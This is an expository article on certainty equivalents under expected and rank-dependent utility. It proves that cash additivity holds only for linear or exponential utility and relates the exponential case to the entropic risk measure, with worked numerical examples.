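# Certainty equivalents under rank-dependent and exponential utility: cash additivity and the entropic risk measure

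## What is a certainty equivalent under expected and rank-dependent utility?

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a decision maker values as much as an uncertain payoff. If someone would trade a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing for a sure 40, but not for any smaller amount, then 40 is their certainty equivalent for the toss. The concept comes from decision theory and is useful in insurance and finance because it reduces a probability distribution to one number, in the same units as a premium or a capital reserve.

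The certainty equivalent depends on how the decision maker combines outcomes with probabilities. Expected utility, for which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms in the 1940s, converts each amount of money into a utility and averages the utilities using the ordinary probabilities. Rank-dependent utility, a generalisation from the early 1980s, also reweights the probabilities according to each outcome's rank from best to worst. Under both theories, exponential utility makes the certainty equivalent cash additive, meaning that adding a sure amount to the payoff raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. When the probabilities are not reweighted, the negative of the exponential certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure of mathematical finance.

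### From utility back to money

Let X be a random payoff: an uncertain amount of money, larger being better, that always lies between some fixed lower and upper limit. A utility function u gives the value of each amount to the decision maker. It is continuous, and it is strictly increasing, so more money is always better. Expected utility, E[u(X)], is the average of u over the possible outcomes, each counted with its probability. That average is in units of utility, and a last step undoes u to return to money:

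C(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

With the exponential utility u(x) = (1 − exp(−γx))/γ and γ = 0.01, the utility of 0 is 0 and the utility of 100 is about 63.2, so the same toss for 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 31.6. The sure amount with that utility is 38.0. The expected value of the toss is 50, so this decision maker would give up 12 on average to be rid of the risk. The constant γ is the absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′. Tsanakas and Desli (2003) point out in *Risk measures and theories of choice* that absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth for exponential utility, falls with wealth for logarithmic utility and rises with wealth for quadratic utility.

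The oldest use of the idea is Daniel Bernoulli's answer to the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, reports that people would usually pay no more than about 4 to play. Bernoulli used the logarithm as the utility function, which gives an expected utility of log 4 and therefore a certainty equivalent of 4.

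The St Petersburg payoff is unbounded and would have no finite certainty equivalent under a linear utility. A bounded payoff has exactly one certainty equivalent when u is continuous and strictly increasing. If X always lies between a and b, then E[u(X)] lies between u(a) and u(b). Some sure amount has exactly this utility because u is continuous, and only one does because u is strictly increasing. If u is not continuous, there may be no certainty equivalent. For example, if u(x) = x below 50 and x + 100 from 50 upwards, the toss has an expected utility of 100, but no sure amount has that utility. There may be several certainty equivalents if u is not strictly increasing. If u is flat from 50 upwards, a payoff that never falls below 50 is exactly as good as every sure amount from 50 upwards.

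Replacing u by v = αu + β, with α > 0, does not change the certainty equivalent C(X). Since E[v(X)] = αE[u(X)] + β, an amount c satisfies v(c) = E[v(X)] exactly when u(c) = E[u(X)]. One can therefore set u(0) = 0 or fix the value of u′(0) whenever convenient.

### Why reweight probabilities, and why not one at a time

Expected utility uses one curve to describe both how a person values money and their attitude to risk. Wakker remarks that most people are briefly disappointed to learn that risk aversion is nothing but a concave utility function, since utility seems to concern how people value money, and one would expect an attitude to risk to show in how they treat probabilities.

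The French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 a well-known pattern of choice that no utility function can reproduce under expected utility. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, present it with 100 equally likely states. Option A pays 1 million francs in the first 11 states. Option B pays nothing in the first state and 5 million in the next ten. In the other 89 states, both options pay the same sum s. People typically choose A when s is 1 million, which makes A a sure million. They typically choose B when s is zero, which means either option will probably pay nothing. Under expected utility, the 89 shared states add 0.89u(s) to both sides, so s cannot affect the choice. With u(0) = 0, choosing A when s is 1 million requires u(5 million) to be less than 1.1 times u(1 million), and choosing B when s is zero requires it to be more.

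Applying a function to each outcome's probability before averaging, the obvious repair and one psychologists had proposed since the 1940s, can value a gamble below its worst payoff. Suppose the function squares each probability and money is left unchanged. A gamble with equal chances of paying 100 and 99.9 is then worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 99.9, or about 50. A sure 99 keeps its full weight of 1 and is worth 99, so the rule ranks it above the gamble, which always pays at least 99.9. Lowering the 100 to 99.9 then raises the gamble's value from about 50 to 99.9, because the two outcomes merge into one with probability 1.

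Using square roots instead of squares doesn't help, because the same gamble would then be worth about 141, more than the most it can pay. Wakker shows that the only well-behaved function free of such jumps is the one that leaves probabilities unchanged, because the weight of two merged outcomes must equal the sum of their separate weights, and an increasing function with that property is a straight line. The rule violates first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that one payoff cannot be worse than another if it is at least as likely to exceed every given amount. Quiggin and Fisher (1989), in *Generalised Utility Theories*, list several models from the 1970s and early 1980s that give up dominance, transitivity or both, including Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory.

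### The rank-dependent formula

Rank-dependent utility avoids this problem by transforming the probability of receiving more than a given amount. Consider a payoff of 90, 60 or 0, each with probability 1/3. We can compute its expected value in layers. The first 60 arrives with probability 2/3 and a further 30 with probability 1/3, which gives 40 + 10 = 50. The probabilities to transform are 2/3, the chance of receiving more than 0, and 1/3, the chance of receiving more than 60.

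A weighting function w is an increasing map from [0,1] onto [0,1], so w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. With w(p) = p², the first layer gets weight 4/9 and the second gets 1/9, so the payoff is worth (4/9) × 60 + (1/9) × 30 = 30. As two prizes approach each other, the layer between them shrinks to zero, so the value does not jump. The gamble on 100 or 99.9 is now worth 99.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 99.925, which lies between the two prizes.

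Utility enters by measuring the layers in utility instead of money. For outcomes x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the rank-dependent utility V(X) is

V(X) = u(xₙ) + the sum, over i from 1 to n − 1, of w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)).

Collecting the terms in each u(xᵢ) gives the same thing as a weighted average, in which outcome xᵢ has the weight

w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

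The best outcome gets w(p₁). Every other outcome gets the amount by which w rises when its probability joins those of all the better outcomes. The weights add up to w(1) = 1, and this rules out the explosions of the earlier rule. In the three-prize example they are 1/9 for 90, 3/9 for 60 and 5/9 for 0, though all three prizes are equally likely. For a payoff with a continuous distribution the layers become infinitely thin and the sum becomes an integral:

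V(X) = ∫₀^∞ w(P(u(X) > t)) dt − ∫₋∞^0 [1 − w(P(u(X) > t))] dt.

This is a Choquet integral. The certainty equivalent is again the sure amount whose utility equals V(X), so C(X) = u⁻¹(V(X)). It exists and is unique for the same reasons as before, since V(X) is an average of utilities. Setting w(p) = p restores expected utility. Rescaling u still leaves C(X) unchanged, but w is unique for a given preference, as Van Oosten and Wang (2025) note in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* for a continuous, strictly increasing w.

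For the toss for 100 or 0, squaring the probability gives the prize of 100 a weight of w(1/2) = 1/4. With γ = 0.01, the four possible cases are as follows.

| Utility | Weighting | V, in units of utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x | none | 50 | 50 |
| exponential | none | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| u(x) = x | p² | 25 | 25 |
| exponential | p² | 15.8 | 17.2 |

*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses the weighting to represent the attitude to risk and the utility function to represent the attitude to wealth. But the table shows that the utility function also reflects some attitude to risk, because exponential utility alone lowers the value of the toss by 12. This effect nearly disappears for small stakes. If the toss is for 1 or 0, exponential utility alone gives 0.499, almost the expected value of 0.5, while weighting alone still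 halves the expected value to 0.25.

The new formula also allows the Allais choices. With w(p) = p², choosing the sure million requires u(5 million) to be less than 2.99 times u(1 million), and choosing B when the shared sum is zero requires it to be more than 1.21 times. Exponential utility with γ equal to one per million francs gives a ratio of 1.57, so a person with these preferences makes both typical choices. This happens because the one-in-a-hundred chance of ending with nothing carries a weight of 1 − 0.99², or nearly 2 per cent, against a sure million, but the same difference between an 11 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of winning carries a weight of only 0.11² − 0.10², or about a fifth of 1 per cent.

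### The axioms behind the two models

In Tsanakas and Desli's version, expected utility follows from four requirements on preferences. The decision maker can compare any two payoffs, and does so transitively. Small changes in a distribution do not suddenly reverse preferences. A payoff that dominates another is preferred to it. The fourth requirement, independence, is that if X is at least as good as Y, then a lottery that yields X with some probability and a third payoff Z otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with Y in place of X. The Allais choices violate independence but not the other three requirements.

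Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, kept the order and dominance axioms and relaxed independence. Wakker illustrates the weaker condition with two bets on a die that rank the faces in the same order by prize and pay the same on one face. Changing that shared prize must not reverse the preference between the bets, provided that the ranking of the faces stays the same in both. Chew and Wakker call this the comonotonic sure-thing principle, after the statistician Leonard Savage's stronger sure-thing principle, which applies even when the ranking changes. The Allais choices are compatible with the weaker principle because lowering the shared sum from 1 million to zero changes the ranking of the states. Critics questioned the mathematics of Quiggin's original derivation, and Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, resolved the problem with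 a minor modification of the axioms.

Two payoffs X and Y are comonotonic if they rise and fall together, meaning there is no pair of states in which X is higher in the first and Y is higher in the second. Neither can hedge the other. A house and its fire insurance are a standard example of the opposite, since the policy pays when the house burns.

Menahem Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987) derives the weighting function differently, by requiring independence for mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. A mixture of payments means holding, say, half of X and half of Z at once, with no lottery to decide between them. EconPort's *The Dual Theory* lists five axioms: only the distribution of a payoff matters, and preferences form a complete order, are continuous, respect dominance, and satisfy this "dual" independence. Together they are equivalent to rank-dependent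 utility with u(x) = x. In Cominetti and Torrico (2013), *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, dual independence applies only when the payoffs are comonotonic. The running example, with w(p) = p² and linear utility, shows why this restriction is needed. A sure 26 is preferred to a ticket that pays 100 on heads, which is worth 25. Mixing each half and half with a ticket that pays 100 on tails turns the sure 26 into a gamble on 13 or 63, worth 25.5, and the heads ticket into a sure 50. The preference reasonably reverses, because the tails ticket hedges the heads ticket.

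Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, tested how well the weaker axiom describes people's choices, using a broader set of choices than the classical counterexamples. Contrary to their expectations, it performed no better than full independence, and they concluded that rank-dependent models in full generality do not describe behaviour better than expected utility does. Cominetti and Torrico question the Allais pattern itself. They translate a similar choice into a driver's choice of route beyond a bridge that may be closed, and suggest that the inconsistency might disappear once people see that they can decide after learning whether the bridge is open. The Allais choices are therefore a good reason to want a theory with weighted probabilities, but much weaker evidence that people follow one. The certainty equivalent is well defined whether or not they do.

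### What all these certainty equivalents have in common

Four properties hold for every u and w of the kinds described, and each has a short proof.

*Normalisation.* A sure amount is its own certainty equivalent, so C(c) = c. When X always equals c, the probability of receiving more than x is 1 for x below c and 0 for x at or above c. Since w(1) = 1 and w(0) = 0, w leaves these probabilities unchanged. Therefore V(X) = u(c), and applying the inverse of u gives c.

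*Law invariance.* Payoffs with the same probability distribution have the same certainty equivalent, even if they pay out in different states, because the formula for V depends on X only through the probabilities P(X > x). For example, if two tickets on a fair coin toss pay the same amount, one on heads and the other on tails, they have the same certainty equivalent.

The certainty equivalent C is monotone, meaning that C(X) ≥ C(Y) whenever X pays at least as much as Y in every state. For such X and Y, P(X > x) ≥ P(Y > x) for every x. Weighting the probabilities preserves this inequality because w is increasing. Integrating also preserves it, as does applying u⁻¹, which is increasing too. The proof uses only the inequality between the probabilities, so it establishes the stronger result that C respects first-order stochastic dominance.

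If X always lies between a and b, so does its certainty equivalent, because monotonicity gives C(a) ≤ C(X) ≤ C(b) and normalisation gives C(a) = a and C(b) = b. The certainty equivalent can equal one of these bounds. In Wakker's example of an extreme pessimist, w(p) = 0 for every p below 1 and w jumps to 1 at p = 1, so the certainty equivalent of every payoff is its worst outcome.

Scoring a payoff by its mean minus a multiple of its variance is common, but Cominetti and Torrico show that rules of this type can violate monotonicity. The toss for 100 or 0 has mean 50 and variance 2,500. With a multiple of 0.03, its score is 50 − 75 = −25, which is lower than the score of receiving nothing, even though the toss never pays less than 0.

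Conversely, Cominetti and Torrico state that any rule for valuing payoffs that is law invariant, normalised, strictly monotone and continuous, and that satisfies independence, must be a certainty equivalent under expected utility, with the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some u.

"Normalisation" can refer to either of two conditions, one stronger than the other. Cominetti and Torrico's basic definition of a risk measure requires only that the value of 0 be 0. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) includes the stronger condition, that a sure c has value c, in its definition of a certainty equivalent, so that preferences and certainty equivalents determine each other. The weaker condition does not imply the stronger one. For example, expected exponential utility, before it is converted back to money, assigns 0 the value 0 but a sure 100 the value 63.2. Under cash additivity the two conditions are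 equivalent, because C(c) = C(0 + c) = C(0) + c, which equals c exactly when C(0) = 0.

### Payoffs, losses and the sign of risk

In the definitions above, X is money received, and w acts on the probability of receiving more than a given amount. The risk measure ρ(X) = −C(X) is the capital that the holder must add to make the position acceptable. For the toss under exponential utility, ρ is −38.0, so the holder could take out 38.0 and be as well off as with nothing.

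Much of the literature uses losses rather than payoffs. Actuaries write claims as positive numbers, and Cominetti and Torrico study travel times, which are better when shorter. A payoff X corresponds to the loss L = −X, and the sure loss exactly as bad as L is −C(−L). If u is the utility function for payoffs, the disutility of a loss l is −u(−l), which is convex in l when u is concave.

The weighting function needs more care. The chance of receiving more than x is the chance of losing less than −x, which is 1 minus the chance of losing at least −x. Passing this through w and subtracting the result from 1 gives the weight that the large losses carry. A loss with probability s of exceeding a given size therefore has the weight

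g(s) = 1 − w(1 − s),

which Tsanakas and Desli call the conjugate of w. For w(p) = p² it is g(s) = 2s − s². A half chance of losing 100 then has the weight g(1/2) = 3/4, and with linear utility the gamble is as bad as a sure loss of 75. Someone who carried the square over unchanged would get 25, and would have turned a cautious decision maker into a reckless one. A w that lies below the diagonal is pessimistic about gains; the matching g lies above it.

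The same substitution applies when payoffs are counted from the bottom. Chew and Epstein rank outcomes from worst to best and transform the probability of receiving a given amount or less. Wakker notes that neither direction has any empirical advantage, because every preference represented by one version can be represented by the other after replacing w(p) by 1 − w(1 − p). *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* applies the weighting to losses of utility. It represents Conditional Value-at-Risk, the average over the worst share 1 − α of outcomes, with the function min{p/(1 − α), 1}. For payoffs this becomes w(p) = max{0, (p − α)/(1 − α)}, which is zero up to α and then rises linearly to 1, so the best share α of outcomes gets no weight.

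## When does adding a sure amount raise the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount?

Under logarithmic utility, a payoff of 100 or 200 with equal chances has a certainty equivalent of √(100 × 200) = 141.4. Adding 100 to both outcomes raises the certainty equivalent to √(200 × 300) = 244.9, an increase of 103.5.

The surplus of 3.5 arises because a person with logarithmic utility becomes less averse to a given risk as they get richer. For a smooth, concave u, Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, give the approximation

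C(X) ≈ E[X] − ½ A(E[X]) Var[X],

where A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x) is the absolute risk aversion at x. The variance is 2,500 with or without the extra 100. For the logarithm A(x) = 1/x, so the deduction for risk falls from 8.3 at a mean of 150 to 5.0 at a mean of 250. Quadratic utility, whose absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, errs in the other direction. With u(x) = x − x²/1000, which increases up to x = 500, the certainty equivalent goes from 146.4 to 245.0, a rise of only 98.6. This suggests that absolute risk aversion has to be constant. The suggestion is right, although an approximation cannot prove it.

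Cash additivity, the requirement that C(X + m) = C(X) + m for every sure amount m, restricts choices as well as valuations. A person with logarithmic utility prefers a sure 142 to the toss for 100 or 200. Add 100 to both options and they prefer the toss, which is now worth 244.9 against a sure 242. Cominetti and Torrico show that a normalised valuation is cash additive exactly when such reversals never happen. If it is cash additive, adding m raises the value of both options by m and does not change their order. Conversely, the decision maker is indifferent between X and a sure C(X). If adding m to both preserves that indifference, X + m is as good as a sure C(X) + m, so C(X + m) = C(X) + m. In their traffic setting, cash additivity means that a driver's choice between two routes to a junction does not depend on a later stretch of road that always takes the same time.

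### The theorem for expected utility

Suppose u is continuous and strictly increasing on the real line. The certainty equivalent C(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) is cash additive if and only if u is, up to scale and origin, either linear, u(x) = x, or exponential, u(x) = (1 − exp(−γx))/γ for some γ ≠ 0. A positive γ describes a risk-averse person and a negative γ a risk-seeking one.

Under both linear and exponential utility, adding a sure amount m raises the certainty equivalent by exactly m. For linear utility, C(X) is the expected value, and E[X + m] = E[X] + m. For exponential utility, C(X) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)]. Adding m to X multiplies the expectation by exp(−γm), which adds −γm to the logarithm and therefore m to C(X).

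The proof that no other utility function gives a cash-additive certainty equivalent starts with a fixed m and a second utility function, v(x) = u(x + m). The certainty equivalent of X under v is the amount c with u(c + m) = E[u(X + m)], so c = C(X + m) − m. By cash additivity, this equals C(X). So u and v give every payoff the same certainty equivalent.

Two utility functions can do this only if they differ in scale and origin alone. To see why, take a payoff that pays H with probability q and a smaller amount L otherwise, and let c be its certainty equivalent under both functions. Then

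(u(c) − u(L)) / (u(H) − u(L)) = q = (v(c) − v(L)) / (v(H) − v(L)).

As q runs from 0 to 1, c runs through every amount from L to H, so v is a straight-line function of u on that interval. The interval can be as wide as one likes, so the same straight line applies everywhere. For each m there are therefore numbers a(m) and b(m), with b(m) positive, such that

u(x + m) = a(m) + b(m)u(x) for every x.

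It remains to solve this equation. Since the origin of u is arbitrary, let u(0) = 0. Putting x = 0 gives a(m) = u(m), so u(x + m) = u(m) + b(m)u(x). Swapping x and m does not change the left side, so u(m) + b(m)u(x) = u(x) + b(x)u(m). Rearranging gives

(b(m) − 1)/u(m) = (b(x) − 1)/u(x)

for all x and m other than 0. Each side depends on a different variable, so both equal some constant k, and b(m) = 1 + k u(m).

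If k = 0, then b(m) = 1 and u(x + m) = u(x) + u(m). This is Cauchy's equation, and its only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin. If k is not 0, then

b(x + m) = 1 + k u(m) + k b(m)u(x) = b(m) + b(m)(b(x) − 1) = b(m)b(x).

The logarithm of b then satisfies Cauchy's equation, so b(x) = exp(−γx) for some nonzero γ. Hence u(x) = (exp(−γx) − 1)/k. Since u is increasing, we can rescale it to (1 − exp(−γx))/γ.

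The proof uses only payoffs with two outcomes, so cash additivity for those payoffs is enough to determine the shape of u. But the proof needs cash additivity to hold for every sure amount m. For example, the function u(x) = x + 0.1 sin(2πx) is strictly increasing and satisfies u(x + 1) = u(x) + 1, so adding 1 to a payoff always raises its certainty equivalent by exactly 1. But under this function, a coin toss that pays 0 or 0.5 has a certainty equivalent of 0.164, and adding 0.5 to both outcomes raises it to 0.836, an increase of 0.672.

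### Origins, and how smooth u has to be

The ideas in this proof predate modern risk theory. Mathematicians call u⁻¹ of an average of u a quasi-linear mean. *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) reviews the axiomatic work on such means from the late 1920s and the 1930s, including contributions by Andrey Kolmogorov and Bruno de Finetti. That work already dealt with certainty equivalents. Mitio Nagumo had published on the same means by 1930. *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, includes the lemma that two functions giving the same means differ only in scale and origin.

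Actuaries later disagreed about whom to credit for the theorem. Goovaerts (1992), in *Letter to the Editors*, objected to an article that credited Karl Borch with a version for insurance premiums, and named Hans Gerber's 1974 paper instead. The journal's editors added that Borch had treated preferences that do not depend on initial wealth, and had himself credited Johann Pfanzagl's 1959 work. Both attributions can stand because they concern different theorems. Independence of initial wealth is cash additivity, whereas Gerber's *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* used a stronger condition, that premiums add up over statistically independent risks.

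Gerber needed the stronger condition. His premium P for a claim S solves E[u(P − S)] = 0, with u(0) = 0. Adding a sure amount to S raises P by the same amount for any u, because P − S does not change. Cash additivity therefore does not restrict u in his setting, although it nearly determines u for a certainty equivalent.

The published proofs also differ in how smooth they assume u to be. Gerber assumed a continuous u whose right-hand derivative never increases, which makes it concave, and his proof differentiates twice. Luan (2001), in *Insurance Premium Calculations with Anticipated Utility Theory*, also used the equation u(x + m) = a(m) + b(m)u(x) but solved it by differentiating. Pitera and Rásonyi (2023), in *Utility-Based Acceptability Indices*, state that the exponential is the only cash-additive case among utility functions that are twice continuously differentiable, concave and bounded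 above, a class that excludes linear utility.

Cominetti and Torrico assume only that u is continuous and strictly increasing, and they prove that it is smooth. Since an increasing function is differentiable at almost every point, they start from one such point and use cash additivity for two-outcome payoffs to show that u is differentiable at 0, and then at every other point. The utility function then satisfies the differential equation u′ = 1 − γu with u(0) = 0, whose solution is exponential, or linear if γ = 0. The algebraic solution given above needs no stronger assumptions than theirs. Avoiding a smoothness assumption matters for interpretation because nobody can observe whether a person's utility function has a second derivative.

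### Why the probability weighting drops out

For any continuous weighting function w, rank-dependent utility is cash additive if and only if u is linear or exponential. Luan proved this for twice-differentiable functions, with a convex utility for claims and a concave weighting of their probabilities. Cominetti and Torrico again needed only continuity and monotonicity.

Payoffs with two outcomes show why w has no influence. If X pays H with probability p and L otherwise, its rank-dependent utility is

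V(X) = w(p)u(H) + (1 − w(p))u(L).

With q = w(p), this is the expected utility of a gamble that pays H with probability q. Because w is continuous and runs from 0 to 1, q takes every value from 0 to 1 as p varies. The two-outcome payoffs therefore give the same set of equations as under expected utility, with q in place of p. The lemma and the solution of the functional equation still apply, so u must be linear or exponential.

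In the other direction, one has to check payoffs with any number of outcomes. Exponential utility satisfies u(x + m) = u(m) + exp(−γm)u(x). Adding m to a payoff keeps its outcomes in the same order, so each outcome keeps its decision weight. The weights sum to 1, and therefore

V(X + m) = u(m) + exp(−γm)V(X) = u(m) + exp(−γm)u(C(X)) = u(C(X) + m).

Applying u⁻¹ gives C(X + m) = C(X) + m. The same argument with every factor exp(−γm) replaced by 1 covers linear utility.

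The table gives certainty equivalents for the two tosses with and without the weighting function w(p) = p², using γ = 0.01 for exponential utility and the same quadratic function as before.

| Utility | Weighting | 100 or 200 | 200 or 300 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logarithmic | none | 141.4 | 244.9 | 103.5 |
| logarithmic | p² | 118.9 | 221.3 | 102.4 |
| quadratic | none | 146.4 | 245.0 | 98.6 |
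| quadratic | p² | 122.5 | 221.6 | 99.1 |
| exponential | none | 138.0 | 238.0 | 100 |
| exponential | p² | 117.2 | 217.2 | 100 |
| linear | none | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| linear | p² | 125 | 225 | 100 |

Probability weighting lowers every certainty equivalent by more than 20, but it doesn't affect whether cash additivity holds. A person who is pessimistic about probabilities can therefore discount a risk by the same amount at every level of wealth, as can someone who takes probabilities at face value.

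### The exception: quantiles

The theorem fails for one kind of discontinuous weighting function, where w(p) is 0 for every p below some threshold t and 1 from t upwards. In the layer formula, a layer of the payoff then counts in full if the chance of receiving it is at least t, and otherwise does not count. The layers that count add up to the utility of a single amount, the highest level that X exceeds with probability at least t (or the limit of such levels). Applying u⁻¹ returns that amount, so the certainty equivalent does not depend on u.

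With t = 1/2, a payoff of 90, 60 or 0 with equal chances has a certainty equivalent of 60 for every u, because the chance of receiving at least 60 is 2/3, which is above t, and the chance of receiving 90 is 1/3, which is below it. Adding 100 to each outcome raises the certainty equivalent to 160 for every u, including logarithmic utility. Certainty equivalents of this kind are quantiles, and adding a sure amount shifts a quantile by that amount. With t = 0.99, the negative of C is the 99 per cent Value-at-Risk, a standard risk measure in banking, which Cominetti and Torrico list among the risk measures that satisfy cash additivity.

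The proof fails because the certainty equivalent of a two-outcome payoff is now always either H or L, so we can't use it to infer the curvature of u.

A single intermediate weight is enough to restore the theorem. Suppose that w takes some value q strictly between 0 and 1, and let φ be the function that converts utilities on the scale of u into utilities on the scale of v(x) = u(x + m). Equal certainty equivalents for two-outcome payoffs imply

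φ(qs + (1 − q)t) = qφ(s) + (1 − q)φ(t) whenever s ≥ t.

If φ rose above the straight line joining two points on its graph, there would be a leftmost point between them where the gap is largest. By the equation, the gap there would be an average of a gap slightly to the right, which is no larger, and one slightly to the left, which is strictly smaller. That is impossible, and the same reasoning rules out a dip below the line. So φ is straight and the rest of the proof applies. A rank-dependent certainty equivalent is therefore cash additive exactly when either u is linear or exponential, or w takes only the values 0 and 1.

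### Multiplying the payoff instead

Scale invariance means that C(kX) = kC(X) for every k > 0, so doubling all the stakes doubles the certainty equivalent. Logarithmic utility is scale invariant, although it isn't cash additive. Doubling the toss for 100 or 200 gives √(200 × 400) = 282.8, twice 141.4. Exponential utility with γ = 0.01 isn't scale invariant, since the doubled toss is worth 256.6 instead of 276.0, twice its original value.

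For positive payoffs, the utility functions that qualify follow from the result already proved. Write each amount x as exp(y), so that multiplying x by k adds log k to y. Utility as a function of y must then satisfy the same equation as before, so it is linear or exponential in y, which makes u a logarithm or a power of x. Luan's version for rank-dependent utility allows only u(x) = a + bx^q with b and q positive. It omits the logarithm because Luan's claims can be zero and utility must be finite there. Bäuerle and Rieder include the logarithm. As with cash additivity, a continuous w can have any shape.

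Only linear utility gives both cash additivity and scale invariance. Luan uses this to show that a rank-dependent premium that is additive over comonotonic risks must have linear utility. Every risk is comonotonic with itself and with any sure amount, so additivity over comonotonic risks implies both properties. A model with both properties must therefore represent attitudes to risk entirely through the weighting function w, as Yaari's dual theory does.

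Scale invariance requires that making a bet 100 times larger, in the same currency, also makes its certainty equivalent 100 times larger. Exponential utility fails this requirement whatever the currency. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that γ is a rate per unit of money, so changing the unit changes γ but not preferences. If one new unit is worth 100 old ones, γ becomes 100 times as large.

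### Weights that change with the level

So far w has been the same at every level of wealth. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, studies what happens when it varies. The setting is choice under ambiguity, where events have no agreed probabilities and the decision maker gives each event A a weight ν(A). These weights need not add up as probabilities do. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which probabilities are known and the weight of an event is w applied to its probability. In Ozbek's model, the weights depend on the certainty equivalent itself, so a payoff has certainty equivalent v if its weighted average, computed with the weights for level v, equals v.

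For instance, let the weight of A at level v be 0.3 + 0.2v, so that the person becomes more willing to bet on A as they become better off. A bet that yields a utility of 0.4 if A happens and 0 otherwise has the value v that solves 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.2v) = v, which is about 0.130. Adding 0.5 to both outcomes raises the value to about 0.674, an increase of about 0.54.

Ozbek proves that within this model the value rises by exactly the amount added if and only if the weights are the same at every level. That fixed weights give this property is a standard result. The converse follows from how the weights are inferred from choices. If a person is indifferent between a sure v and a bet that yields v + a when A happens and v − b when it does not, the weight of A at level v must be b/(a + b). If the value always rises by the amount added, adding the same amount to both options preserves the indifference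 and leaves a and b unchanged, so A has the same weight at the new level.

Ozbek measures both the payoffs and the added amount in units of utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result applies directly to cash only if utility is linear in money. Under exponential utility, adding an amount of money m multiplies both a and b by exp(−γm), which leaves b/(a + b) unchanged, so the argument also works for cash. Cash additivity therefore requires both constant event weights and a utility function of the right shape. Standard rank-dependent utility assumes constant event weights, so its theorem restricts only u.

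### Prices that do not depend on wealth or fixed costs

Cash additivity lets one value a payoff without knowing how much money its holder already has. Suppose a ticket pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. An owner with other wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility would sell it for no less than 41.4. The same person without the ticket would pay at most 38.2 for it, since √(61.8 × 161.8) = 100. At a wealth of 200, the selling and buying prices are 44.9 and 43.8. Under exponential utility with γ = 0.01, all four prices are 38.0.

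Barrieu and El Karoui (2018), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures*, derive the buying price for someone with exponential utility whose existing position W may itself be risky. The highest acceptable price π leaves the buyer no worse off, so C(W + X − π) = C(W). Since π is a sure amount, cash additivity takes it outside, and

π = C(W + X) − C(W).

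If W is a sure amount, it cancels and π = C(X), but a risky W generally does not cancel. For example, someone who already holds a ticket paying 100 on tails would pay 62.0 for the ticket on heads, because the two tickets together pay a sure 100. Independent risks in W cancel only under the stronger property that Gerber studied.

Subtracting a sure cost likewise lowers the certainty equivalent by exactly that cost. Liu and Saona consider an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The investor chooses a scoring rule, which sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome, and the analyst then decides whether to buy information before forecasting. In one example, success and failure are equally likely, and the rule pays 1 for a forecast on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. Information raises the chance of being right from 1/2 to 3/4. With exponential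 utility and a risk aversion of log 2, the certainty equivalent of the payment is 0.415 without information and 0.678 with it, before subtracting the cost. The analyst therefore buys the information if it costs less than the difference, 0.263. The investor can compare scoring rules by this difference without knowing the analyst's cost.

With logarithmic utility, subtracting one certainty equivalent from the other does not give the most an analyst would pay for the information. For an analyst with a wealth of 1, the two certainty equivalents differ by 0.268, but the analyst would pay at most 0.252. At a price of 0.26, the investor would expect the analyst to buy, but the analyst would refuse.

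Under exponential utility, past gains and losses also don't affect later decisions. Bäuerle and Rieder study someone who must decide when to stop a process that brings rewards or costs until it ends, such as a house owner who pays for upkeep while waiting for a better offer. For a general utility function, the best time to stop can depend on the total accumulated so far, so any method of computing it has to keep track of that total. Under exponential utility, the total multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option is best. The owner needs to consider only the current offer, the time left and what earlier offers have revealed about the market.

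## When is the exponential certainty equivalent the entropic risk measure?

Under expected utility, exponential utility is the only risk-averse kind that makes the certainty equivalent cash additive. To find that certainty equivalent, set u(c) = E[u(X)] with u(x) = (1 − exp(−γx))/γ. This gives exp(−γc) = E[exp(−γX)], and taking logarithms gives

C(X) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)].

For the toss that pays 100 or 0, this is again 38.0 at γ = 0.01. The entropic risk measure is

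ρ(X) = (1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)],

which is −C(X). This identity depends on four conditions: γ must be positive, the probabilities must be unweighted, X must be money received, and the expectation must be finite.

### The four conditions

If γ is negative, C is still cash additive, but −C penalises diversification, so it is not a convex risk measure. Linear utility, the case γ = 0, gives ρ(X) = −E[X]. *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* (Laeven and Stadje, 2011) includes this case as a limit.

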